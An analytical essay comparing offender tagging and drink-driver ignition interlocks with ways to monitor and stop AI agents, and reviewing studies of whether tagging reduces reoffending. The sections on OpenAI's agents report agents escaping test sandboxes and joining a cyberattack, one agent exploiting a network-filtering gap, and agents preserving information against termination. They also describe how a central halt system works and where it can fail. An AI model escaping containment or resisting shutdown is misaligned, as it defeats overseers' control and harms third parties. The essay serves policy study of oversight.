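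The US relies more on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, under commitments made with the White House in September. An auditor might discover in March that a company had ignored its alerts in January, which could improve the company's later behaviour but would not help the bank. Police and prosecutors can pursue a person who uses an agent to steal if they can identify that person.

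So the bank can tell several people, but none of them is obliged to answer at once. In tagging, every wearer has a named authority that responds to breaches. The cheapest remedy would be to require a staffed contact as a condition of registering an agent, with separate time limits for acknowledging an alert, deciding what to do and reporting the result. Tagging contracts set a time limit only for sending the paperwork, and that is the part of the process officials can now measure.

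### How many people it would take

A rough calculation shows how large a job this could become. It rests on four assumptions:

- Ten million agents are running at any one time throughout the year.
- Each produces 18.5 alerts a year. This is the lowest rate for tagging in England and Wales: 530,000 alerts divided by the 28,687 people whom *Electronic monitoring statistics publication England and Wales March 2026* (2026) recorded as tagged.
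- A person spends five minutes on each alert.
- A full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year.

staff = 10,000,000 × 18.5 × 5 ÷ 60 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 9,600

The alert rate is the least certain of these numbers, because nobody has measured an equivalent for agents in general use. An agent may open hundreds of files in an evening, whereas a tag wearer who stays at home does little that could trigger an alert. The share of alerts that software dismisses matters just as much, so the next table varies both, along with the time that people spend on the remaining alerts.

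| Scenario | Alerts that people read each year | Minutes per alert | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tagging rate, no sorting | 185 million | 5 | 9,600 |
| Highest tagging rate, no sorting | 1.05 billion | 5 | 54,500 |
| One alert per agent per day, no sorting | 3.65 billion | 5 | 190,000 |
| Lowest rate, software dismisses 90% | 18.5 million | 5 | 960 |
| Lowest rate, software dismisses 90% | 18.5 million | 30 | 5,800 |
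| Lowest rate, software dismisses 99% | 1.85 million | 30 | 580 |

Dismissing 90% of alerts cuts staff by 90% only if the remaining alerts take no longer to read. They probably would take longer, because software would dismiss the obvious cases and leave people with the puzzling ones. If each took half an hour, the saving would be about 40%. Auditing a random 1% of the dismissed alerts would add about 95 people to the 580 in the last row.

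Reading alerts may be relatively cheap, though. On the same assumptions, 28 full-time staff could read the tagging system's 530,000 alerts, and even 3 million would need only about 160. The prison and probation service pays up to £8 million a year for 183 specialist tagging posts in probation, or about £44,000 each. At that rate, reading the alerts would cost between £1 million and £7 million, a small part of the £133 million. The bottleneck is the people who have to visit or arrest offenders, recall them to prison or argue cases in court.

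Acting on an alert about an agent should usually take less time than visiting someone's house, but it could still account for most of the cost. If 1% of the 185 million alerts each took five hours, to interview the operator, secure the logs and warn other potential victims, that alone would occupy about 5,800 people. Better sorting would not reduce that number, because all of these alerts would need a response.

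An operator with 100 agents would receive 1,850 alerts a year, which would take about 150 hours to read, or a tenth of one person's job. But staffing one post day and night takes five or six people. Small operators would therefore have to share a monitoring centre, much as courts and prisons all rely on Serco's. The centre would need authority to act when it could not reach the operator, or alerts would go unanswered while the operator's office was closed.

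### Who should pay

At £44,000 a post, the 9,600 staff would cost about £420 million a year, or £42 per agent. If software dismissed 99% of alerts and people spent half an hour on each of the rest, the staffing cost would fall to about £2.50 per agent, plus the cost of the software and of acting on real violations. Tagging costs £4,900 per person partly because somebody has to buy the device, drive to the person's home and fit it.

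The case against charging people for their own monitoring mostly doesn't apply to agents, because an operator chooses to run an agent and keeps the profit, while a person wears a tag under a court order. If the operator doesn't pay for monitoring, the cost falls on taxpayers or on the banks and websites that deal with the agent's mistakes. Model providers could include the fee in their prices, which would be simpler than billing millions of small firms but would miss operators that run downloaded models themselves.

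Charging operators a fee for each alert would reward them for making their detectors less sensitive. A flat fee for each registered agent would avoid this, but it would give operators a reason to run many agents under one identifier or leave some unregistered. It would also be a heavy burden on a hobbyist whose agent sorts family photographs. A fee that rose with the amount of computing an agent used, or with the money it could spend, would be harder to avoid and would better match the harm the agent could do.

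Operators should probably pay for sorting their own alerts, and a levy on operators and providers could fund the public body that handles the serious ones. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is similarly funded by fees from the firms it supervises. Fines would be a poor substitute because they arrive years later and stop when companies comply. The levy would also have to cover staff who are idle on quiet nights. Serco's contract has penalties for missed targets but no rewards for exceeding them, and the ministry had to buy spare capacity separately.

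## Stopping the tracked party from a distance

A tag can show that a man has left his house during his curfew, but it can't bring him back. Someone has to find and detain him under a power of arrest, a warrant or a recall to prison. In England and Wales, probation staff start a recall by asking the prison service to revoke the man's licence, which is his permission to serve the rest of his sentence outside prison. The police then look for him.

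An AI agent might be easier to stop than a tagged offender, because it depends on computers that other people control. Tagging offers no experience of stopping people by controlling something they depend on. A closer comparison is the ignition interlock, which courts and licensing authorities use on drink-drivers.

### The ignition interlock

An ignition interlock is a breath tester connected to a car's starter. Before each journey the driver blows into a handset, where a sensor produces an electric current that increases with the amount of alcohol in the breath. If the reading is over a set limit, the car won't start. In US programmes the limit is often about 0.02% alcohol in the blood, a quarter of the usual limit for driving there.

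The device requires another breath sample a few minutes into the journey and at irregular intervals afterwards, partly to catch drivers who had a sober friend blow for them. If the driver fails a later test, the device records the failure and may sound the horn or flash the lights. It doesn't cut the engine, because a car that loses power on a motorway could kill someone.

Alcohol interlocks work well while they are fitted. *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism* (Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy, 2004) found one randomised trial, in which drivers assigned to an interlock programme were about 64% less likely to reoffend than the comparison group while the device was in the car. A later review of 15 studies, *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas, Beirness and colleagues, 2011),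 found a median fall of 67% in repeat arrests. Neither review found that the benefit lasted after the device was removed, when drivers were arrested about as often as those who had never had one.

The other weakness is that few offenders install an interlock. Many accept a suspended licence instead, and some of them drive anyway. When a court in Hancock County, Indiana, offered house arrest as the alternative, 62% of offenders chose the interlock, according to Voas, Blackman, Tippetts and Marques (2002) in *Evaluation of a program to motivate impaired driving offenders to install ignition interlocks*. That share was high for such a programme. If only one offender in five installs an interlock, and repeat arrests in that group fall by 67%, total repeat arrests fall by about 13%, assuming that offenders with and without interlocks would otherwise have been equally likely to reoffend.

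Studies of state laws measure something closer to this total effect. Kaufman and Wiebe (2016), in *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States*, found 15% fewer alcohol-involved crash deaths in states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drink-driving. *Ignition Interlock Laws* (McGinty, Tung, Shulman-Laniel and colleagues, 2017) covers a longer period and links the same kind of law to a 7% fall in fatal crashes involving a driver over the limit. States that pass strict interlock laws may also police drink-driving harder, so the device may not account for all of either figure.

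Mouthwash can cause a sober driver to fail an interlock test by leaving alcohol in the mouth, but the alcohol fades within about 15 minutes and the device allows another try. A drunk driver can avoid the test by borrowing another car, because the interlock controls one vehicle and not the person.

Just as an offender may have several cars, an AI agent may have several companies that could run it. If one refuses, the agent's operator may be able to move it to another. Even a switch that works every time achieves little if most of the dangerous agents are not connected to it.

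### Ending the process or withdrawing credentials

Someone could stop the Manchester company's purchasing agent at its server in Ireland, at the AI model it uses in Virginia or at its account with the supplier in Singapore.

The most direct method is to end the program in Ireland, which the company or its cloud provider can do within seconds of deciding to. Nothing else has to stop, but the agent may be halfway through a job, which could leave the supplier with an order that nobody will pay for. The command also doesn't stop any copies or sub-agents on other machines. Cloud software often restarts programs that end unexpectedly, so whoever stops the agent also has to turn off the restart.

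This works just as well if the agent uses an openly downloadable model, as long as someone can find and control the machine. A criminal running an agent on his home computer won't end the process because a regulator asks him to. The police would have to visit him, as they visit a wearer who has cut off his tag.

Withdrawing credentials leaves the agent running but takes away its access to other systems. The supplier in Singapore could close the agent's account, or the company's bank could stop it from making payments while still letting it read statements. This is the most selective method, and it works whichever model the agent uses and whoever runs it. Services that check credentials centrally can refuse the agent's next request, but others may keep accepting a credential until it expires, for the same reasons that apply to cancelled agent identifiers.

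Shared credentials make this method less selective. If the Manchester company uses one key for its purchasing agent and its payroll agent, withdrawing the key would stop both, and staff could go unpaid. An agent that has stolen somebody else's password can keep using it after losing its own key.

### Cutting off the model

An agent can't decide what to do next without a model, so the model provider can stop all the agents on an operator's account by suspending it, probably within minutes. If the provider can't tell which account is responsible, it may have to withdraw the model from everyone.

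Withdrawing a large model may be difficult because it runs in data centres around the world, designed so that no single failure takes the whole service down. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, adds that the company may not control all of these data centres. Providers therefore have reason to rehearse a shutdown, although one that can refuse requests centrally doesn't need to stop the model at each data centre.

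The method doesn't work on downloaded models, so an operator who loses access to a commercial model may be able to continue with a downloaded one, perhaps less capably.

### Disabling chips, and Nvidia's objections

Switching off the hardware would stop an agent whatever model it used. A data centre can already do this by cutting the power, but that also stops everything else on the machine. If the chips in Virginia were serving thousands of customers, shutting them down over one purchasing agent's mistake would interrupt service for every customer.

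The disputed proposals would give somebody outside the data centre this power. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (James Petrie, 2024) describes a chip that works only with an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The regulator can stop the chip by declining to renew the licence, without sending an "off" command. With monthly licences, though, the chip could keep working for up to a month after the regulator decides to stop it. Such a system might be useful against smuggling, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent emptying a bank account.

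Petrie thought that an update to their built-in software could let existing chips support the scheme within a year, and that Nvidia's H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. He acknowledged that an owner with the right equipment could attack the chip physically. Doing this to the thousands of chips in a large data centre would be much harder than doing it to one.

Nvidia opposes any such control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government scheme for encrypted phones that officials could unlock. Researchers found flaws in the chip. Reber accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the owner controls them.

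A supporter of licensing can answer some of Nvidia's objections. A regulator could publish the design and tell every buyer about it, so it need not be a secret backdoor, and an optional switch controlled by the owner wouldn't stop an owner who is a smuggler. But publishing the design wouldn't remove the danger of giving one key so much power. Whoever stole the regulator's signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked renewals could gradually shut down legitimate data centres. Until someone has tested such a system against determined attackers, Nvidia's case against putting it in every chip is stronger than the case for it. Its objections are much weaker against a data centre's own power controls or a provider's ability to suspend an account.

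### OpenAI's attempts to stop its own agents

In July 2026, thousands of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down. It later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the US and Australia.

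Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic has admitted that its agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Meta has disclosed that models reached real organisations during tests, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports.

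Stopping the agents didn't undo what they had done. The Hugging Face attack involved compromised accounts on four services, and ending a process at OpenAI does not secure an account on another service.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also set out a new rule for the most serious alerts, under which staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In tagging, an uncertain alert often leads to no action.

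The rule had its first public test a month later, on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, they stopped the run about two hours late.

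The agent was working on an information-search task and seems to have been looking for help with its answer, so the delay may have done little damage. An agent attacking a hospital could do a great deal of damage in the same time.

OpenAI responded by pausing all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

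These pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop its most valuable work for more than a week. But they were voluntary, and OpenAI chose when to start and when it had done enough. A company losing customers to a rival might choose differently.

### How the 35-second halt works

In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs, which it says halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The mechanism is simple. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, explains it in roughly these steps:

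1. A monitoring model reads what the model in training is thinking and doing, and finds a problem.
2. It sends the job's identification number to the halt system, which marks the job as stopped.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. It refuses, and the agent gets no further instructions from the model.

This should take at most 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh, and OpenAI is trying to remove that delay.

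In 35 seconds, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would probably take no more than one, while a thousand agents that each act once a second would take 35,000. The halt also stops only the model's output, so a program that the agent had already started on another machine could keep running.

Stopping time runs from when a person or the monitoring software decides to stop the job. In September, a faster switch would not have shortened the 12 minutes the alert took, but it should have shortened the two and a half hours that followed, provided the link between the monitor and the switch had worked this time.

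OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the company designed its halt system to "fail closed", meaning that model output stops if the system breaks down. An agent therefore can't escape a halt by disabling the system. But a fault in the system also stops every job connected to it, which makes it an obvious target for an attacker who only wants to disrupt OpenAI's research. This trade-off is sensible for unreleased models, but it would be much harder to accept for a model that hospitals and banks were using. The halt system covers only research jobs, and OpenAI has separate procedures for withdrawing its public models.

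OpenAI has also tried to reduce how often it needs the switch. It now trains its most advanced models offline, and if monitoring finds that one has reached the internet, the job is supposed to stop automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate. It is better to find these in a deliberate test than the way they were found in September, but finding them suggests there may be more.

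Some evidence also suggests that models may resist being shut down. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that agents tried to preserve information in case someone terminated them.

### Shutdown duties in law

In 2024, California came close to enacting Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. The requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

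Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that its criteria were based on models' size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's escapes, Newsom signed an executive order directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks may prove more valuable than the push for a switch, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days later.

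In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow a system or shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the main terms:

| Provision | Terms |
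|---|---|
| Systems covered | Computing for training cost over $100 million |
| Operators covered | Earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, if they offer it to others |
| Reporting an incident | Within 15 days |
| Ordinary fine | Up to $2 million a day |
| Fine for defying an emergency order | Up to $20 million a day |

A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so defying an emergency order could cost it about 15 times what it earned. The fines look large enough for a company of that size, but the reporting deadline looks much too long, because the department can't order a company to stop an agent it doesn't know about.

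The larger gap is that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and leaves out incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. The revenue test would also exclude most operators of freely downloadable models.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. That avoids giving the government a powerful new tool, but the company deciding whether to use the switch would lose money by using it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September. Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November, although he hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

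The EU faces a similar argument over testing. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that got out of test environments, and that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has less power over testing, where these escapes began, than over finished products. The Act also requires a "stop" button on high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed that requirement until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review.

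A better rule would cover any model able to act on outside systems, whether or not the developer had released it.

### Mistaken, stolen and misused switches

The main argument for remote disabling is speed. Arresting a tagged man may take days, while a provider can suspend an agent's account before the agent makes its next payment. Suspension is also more certain to stop an agent than a warning or a fine, at least if the agent depends on that provider. The argument is strongest when the agent is doing serious harm and nobody else relies on it.

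People often rely on an AI agent that might be stopped. A mistaken shutdown at a large provider would resemble an outage, so past outages give some idea of the harm. On 16 September 2024, a faulty change to a firewall rule blocked all traffic to the service through which other companies' software used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *API requests, logins, and account creations failing* (2024) reports that the blockage lasted 11 minutes. It also notes that the company's process required a second person to review every such change, though this evidently didn't prevent the mistake.

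Restarting can take longer. In September 2026, a fault caused errors across ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for nearly two hours, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026). After the repair, some people had to pair their phones with Codex again. Pulsetic rated the incident "minor", but a few hours without agents might matter more to a company that uses them to answer customers or schedule deliveries. Agents that stop halfway through a task can also leave mistakes for people to find later.

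Because most alerts about rare violations are false, a system that shut down an agent after every alert would mostly shut down harmless ones. When an alert is uncertain, pausing the agent is less disruptive, since it keeps the agent's work and lets someone restart it. Freezing only the agent's ability to spend money or send data out would be less disruptive still. Full shutdown makes sense when the evidence is strong or the possible harm is very large, as with a model that has escaped its sandbox and can break into other computers.

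The interlock's designers made a similar choice when they let it prevent an engine from starting but not shut off one that is already running. An AI provider could refuse new tasks from a suspect agent while allowing it to finish a delivery schedule or hand over to a person. The comparison no longer holds if finishing the task is itself the harm, so a provider should not let an agent complete a fraudulent transfer just to stop it in an orderly way.

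The shutdown switch might be a more attractive target for thieves than the agents it controls, because someone who could issue false orders could halt a competitor's business or demand a ransom to leave it running. Requiring two people to approve each order, or limiting each order to one operator or one model, would make this harder. But every extra approval delays the shutdown, and speed is the main argument for having the switch. A provider could reasonably let one person on night duty pause a single account and require more people to approve anything wider.

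A government could misuse a switch it legitimately controls, for example by shutting down a system that embarrassed it or competed with a favoured company. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill requires the department to consult commerce and intelligence officials before giving an order, but they belong to the same administration. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within a day or two would be a stronger check, and would not delay the initial shutdown.

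A government might also decline to use its shutdown power. President Trump said in September, days after the latest escape, that the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China. A shutdown power that depends on one official's judgement would be of little use if that official thought the danger exaggerated, so the company's own duty to stop a dangerous agent shouldn't depend on receiving an order.

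## Whether tagging reduces reoffending

A tagged person who commits no new crimes might have behaved just as well without the tag. Researchers therefore need to compare tagged people with similar untagged people, which is hard because courts and prisons don't choose whom to tag at random. If judges tag the people who worry them most, those people may commit more crimes than untagged people even if the tags help. Tagging can also look more effective than it is. It usually requires a fixed address, so an untagged group may include more homeless people, who may be more likely to reoffend whatever the court does.

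Whether tagging reduces reoffending also depends on what it is compared with. Take a burglar who spends three months on a tag. If the alternative was probation, the tag adds a curfew and a way of checking it. If the alternative was prison, the tag leaves him freer to commit burglaries during those three months, but he also keeps his home and perhaps his job, so he may be less likely to offend later. Studies could therefore correctly find that tagging achieves little compared with probation and a lot compared with prison.

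### Pooling the earlier studies

Of the 33 studies in the review that the College of Policing summarises, 17 had enough data to be pooled. Four of these found a statistically significant fall in reoffending (one too large to put down to chance), and two found a significant rise. Together, the 17 studies suggested a small fall that could easily have been due to chance. Seven studies that counted reconvictions or returns to prison found a significant fall overall, while those that counted arrests or parole violations did not.

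Belur, Thornton and colleagues pooled 18 studies in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders*, the later journal version of the same review. They found a significant benefit in studies that measured how quickly people reoffended, but not in those that compared the proportions who reoffended. This may be because tags delay some crimes without preventing them.

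The review also split the studies by the kind of person tagged and the stage of tagging. Sinclair and McAlonan (2025) give the results as odds ratios in *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*. Here a ratio above 1 favours tagging, and a range that includes 1 means tags may have made no difference.

| Who wore the tag, or when | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
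| Sex offenders | 2.41 | 1.66 to 3.49 |
| People tagged instead of going to prison | 1.41 | 1.08 to 1.85 |
| People tagged after leaving prison | 1.46 | 0.83 to 2.56 |
| "High-risk" offenders | 1.03 | 0.54 to 2.10 |
| People tagged before sentence | 0.88 | 0.52 to 1.48 |

If half of an untagged group reoffended, a ratio of 1.41 would mean that about 41% of the tagged group did. The review's best estimates are almost the same for tags that replace prison (1.41) and tags that follow it (1.46), although people often cite the review as evidence that only the first use works. The range is wider for tags that follow prison because the results of those studies varied more or were less precise. The result for sex offenders is stronger, but it comes from only three studies.

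Most studies of tagging and reoffending are small or statistically weak. The four main reviews of tagging contain 24 separate studies, only four of which assigned people to tags at random (Brunton-Smith, 2025, *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring*). One of the four was a Swiss trial with about 240 offenders. Reoffending was roughly ten percentage points lower among tagged offenders than among those who did community service, but the trial was so small that the difference could have been due to chance.

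### Adding a tag to ordinary supervision

Some of the most favourable results come from Florida. Padgett, Bales and Blomberg (2006) studied 75,661 people on home confinement and found that tagged people were less likely to commit new crimes, break the rules of supervision or abscond. Bales and colleagues (2010) compared about 5,000 tagged people with a much larger group under other community supervision and found that tags cut the risk of failing supervision by about 31%, with a smaller effect on violent offenders. Failing supervision is a broader outcome than committing a crime, and both studies relied on statistical adjustment to make the groups comparable.

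In California, Gies and colleagues (2012) compared 258 high-risk sex offenders on GPS parole with 258 on ordinary parole. The arrest rate was more than twice as high in the ordinary parole group. However, GPS was part of a package that included close supervision by parole officers, so the tag may not explain the whole difference.

More recent studies have mixed results. Sinclair and McAlonan cite a New Zealand study by Hawkes, Sellbom and Gilmour (2023), in which the odds of violent reoffending over two years were about half as high for men with GPS tags as for similar men monitored in other ways. They also cite Bouffard and Butler (2024), who found that people on probation in one American state were 19 percentage points less likely to complete their supervision if they had a GPS tag. A tag gives people more rules to break and makes violations easier for officers to notice, so a programme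 could reduce crime and still send more people back to court.

### The 2025 evaluations for England and Wales

Before 2025, the reviews included only one British study of tagged curfews, which covered 261 tagged people. The Ministry of Justice has since published much larger evaluations, all of which use matching. Brunton-Smith's study of police records used 51 characteristics, such as age, previous convictions and type of offence, to estimate how likely each person was to be tagged. It then compared tagged people with untagged people who had similar estimates. For community orders, this produced groups of 10,169 and 9,932 people whose sentences began between April 2016 and March 2017.

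A companion report with the same title, also by Brunton-Smith (2025), uses court records from 2014 to 2018. It separates crimes committed early in the sentence, when most people were still tagged, from later ones. Its figures aren't directly comparable with the police figures, partly because court records leave out offences that end in a caution.

| Sentence or scheme | What the study counted | Tagged | Comparison |
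|---|---|---|---|
| Community order | Proven reoffending within a year | 40% | 51% |
| Suspended sentence | Proven reoffending within a year | 32% | 40% |
| Community order | Court reconviction for a crime in the first 83 days | 17% | 22% |
| Community order | Court reconviction for a crime during the order | 24% | 31% |
| Suspended sentence | Court reconviction for a crime in the first 140 days | 15% | 18% |
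| Suspended sentence | Court reconviction for a crime during the order | 24% | 27% |
| GPS tag for theft, burglary or robbery | Proven reoffending within a year of release | 26% | 33% |
| Alcohol tag after prison | Recall to prison during the tagging order | 24% | 25% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for alcohol tags. The 83 and 140 days are the median times people wore a tag on each type of sentence.

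The main difficulty with both of Brunton-Smith's reports is that everyone in the tagged groups also had a curfew, so the results measure the combined effect of the tag and the curfew. The curfew might have kept some people indoors even if nobody was checking.

The groups may also have differed in ways the records didn't capture. Judges could decline to use a tag if, for instance, someone else in the household refused to have the equipment there, and the data don't identify these cases. A difficult home life might lead both to that refusal and to more crime.

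In the police-records study, the tagged group committed 43% fewer offences than the comparison group over the first three months. It still committed 21% fewer in months seven to twelve, although curfews at that time could last no longer than six months. The later gap could be a lasting benefit of the tag, or the tagged group may have been less inclined to commit crimes from the start. If hidden differences between the groups explained the whole 21%, the tag and curfew would still have had a large effect, reducing offending in the first three months by about 28% instead of 43%.

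In the court-records study, Brunton-Smith used three statistical methods, which gave similar answers, and ran a test that randomly labelled people as tagged. He found no difference between the randomly labelled groups, so the method probably didn't create the result. But this kind of test can't detect unrecorded differences between people who were actually tagged and people who weren't.

### GPS tags for thieves and alcohol tags for drinkers

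Sinclair and McAlonan had a better comparison group, because the GPS scheme for thieves, burglars and robbers leaving prison covered only some police areas, six from April 2021 and later 19. They studied people with sentences of at least a year. The comparison group had similar convictions but went to live outside those areas, so they did not have to wear a tag. Because the scheme was compulsory, judges and probation officers did not select the most promising cases for tagging.

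After matching, the study compared 500 tagged men with 1,208 untagged men. The tagged men's reoffending rate was seven percentage points lower, though the true difference could plausibly be from two to 12 points. At seven points, tagging about 14 men would mean one fewer reoffended. The tagged men also committed fewer offences on average, 0.69 each against 1.04. Among men who reoffended, the tagged and untagged took about the same time to do so. Tagging had no detectable effect on recalls to prison or formal warnings.

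This design could overstate the effect of tagging. The ministry chose the 19 areas partly because their police and probation services already worked together on persistent offenders, which could reduce crime without any tags. The study also dropped anyone who was tagged more than 14 days after release, and a common reason for such delays was that the person had nowhere to live. It couldn't apply the same exclusion in the comparison areas, where nobody was waiting for a tag. Unless the matching fully corrected for this, the tagged group would have had more stable housing, an advantage unrelated to the tags.

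The evidence on alcohol tags is much thinner. *Alcohol Monitoring on Licence* (Youle, Rolls and Foster, 2025) compared 900 people who wore one after leaving prison with 900 similar people who didn't. The rate of recall to prison was 1.5 percentage points lower in the tagged group, but the true effect could have been between a fall of 5.5 points and a rise of 2.4.

Recall is also a poor measure of whether the tag reduces crime. A probation officer can recall someone for missing appointments, and a tag that detects drinking adds another possible reason. The matched sample was also unusual, as 24% of its tagged people were recalled, while 42% of orders in the scheme as a whole ended in recall during the order or shortly afterwards. Youle and colleagues used recall because reoffending data weren't ready, and a later evaluation could reach a different conclusion.

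### When a tag replaces prison

Argentina provided an unusually good opportunity to compare tagging with prison. Courts assigned detainees to judges at random, and some judges were much more willing than others to allow tagging, so whether a man was tagged or imprisoned could depend on which judge he got. In *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2009) used these differences and found that police were substantially less likely to rearrest people who had been tagged than people who had been in prison. How far this applies elsewhere depends on how much harm prison does there, and a short stay in a well-run prison may do less than a long one in an overcrowded jail.

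*Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?* (Williams and Weatherburn, 2022) used differences between judges in the same way in New South Wales, Australia, and also found less reoffending among people who served their sentence on a tag. In both places, the method measures the effect only on people whose treatment depended on which judge they got, not on a murderer whom every judge would lock up or a minor offender whom every judge would tag.

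In 1997 Sweden allowed people sentenced to up to three months in prison to apply for a tag instead. *The effects of electronic monitoring on offenders and their families* (Grenet, Grönqvist and Niknami, 2025) compares changes among offenders covered by the reform with changes among those it left out. This avoids comparing people who chose the tag with people who chose prison, but it assumes that covered and uncovered offenders would have followed similar trends without the reform.

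In the 2022 version of their paper, Grenet and colleagues report that tagging reduced reoffending in Sweden, and they cite keeping a job as one of the main reasons. They estimate that the benefits to society were at least six to nine times the savings on prisons. The offenders had very short sentences, though, so the results provide little evidence about releasing someone who would otherwise serve five years.

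These studies are among the better evidence for tagging, but they don't show that being watched makes people behave better. Tagged people might reoffend less because they stayed out of prison, even if the tag itself had no effect.

### Tagging before trial in Cook County

*Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera, 2022) compares tagging with both jail and release without a tag for people charged in Cook County between July 2013 and December 2015. Its main sample contains 51,348 felony cases. Seven judges worked an irregular rota in the central bond court, so whether a defendant was freed, tagged or jailed depended partly on the day of the hearing. Tagged defendants wore radio-frequency devices and had to stay at home unless they had permission to leave.

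| Outcome before the end of the case | Tag instead of release | Tag instead of jail |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | 5.5 points lower | 7 points higher |
| Any new criminal case | 7.1 points higher | 16 points higher |

The rise in new cases compared with jail is unsurprising, because people at home have more chances to commit crimes. Part of the rise compared with release comes from charges for breaking the rules of the tag, which only tagged people could face, so it may overstate how much tags cause crime. The likelihood of such a charge rose by four percentage points. The likelihood of a low-level charge rose by 3.5 points, and that of a serious charge by 1.6, which could have been chance.

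Tags can also increase arrests by making crimes easier to detect. Suppose released defendants commit 100 crimes without tags and police detect 20% of them, or 20. With tags, the defendants commit only 80 crimes, but police detect 30% of them, or 24. Detected crime rises by a fifth even though actual crime falls by a fifth. At that higher detection rate, crime would have to fall by more than a third before detected crime fell at all. This problem affects every study that relies on arrests or convictions, so the British studies may understate how much crime the tags prevented.

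Rivera tried to allow for this by assuming that police detected every crime by people on tags and half the crime, measured by cost, by people who were released. Even on these very generous assumptions, tags prevented less than $10,000 worth of crime for the average defendant, and possibly none. The first analysis found that tags increased low-level charges compared with release, but a second, which estimated effects for a wider range of defendants, found a slight reduction. The evidence on minor crime is therefore weak, and neither analysis found a clear reduction in serious crime.

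The case for tags is stronger when the alternative is jail. Most of the additional crime cost society little compared with keeping someone in jail, and courts were 4.9 percentage points less likely to sentence tagged defendants to prison or jail afterwards. Rivera also estimated that the crimes a defendant committed over the following four years cost society about $40,000 less after a tag than after jail. But that figure depends heavily on a few murder charges. Assigning murder a lower cost, closer to that of rape, reduced the saving to $71.

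### Why a tag might change behaviour

A thief may behave better because he thinks the tag will help police catch him. In the Florida research, 54% of tagged offenders said they wanted to follow the rules because they felt someone was watching. Rivera's results are consistent with the idea that a higher risk of detection discourages minor crimes but has little effect on serious ones. That would make sense if people plan some thefts but commit many assaults in anger.

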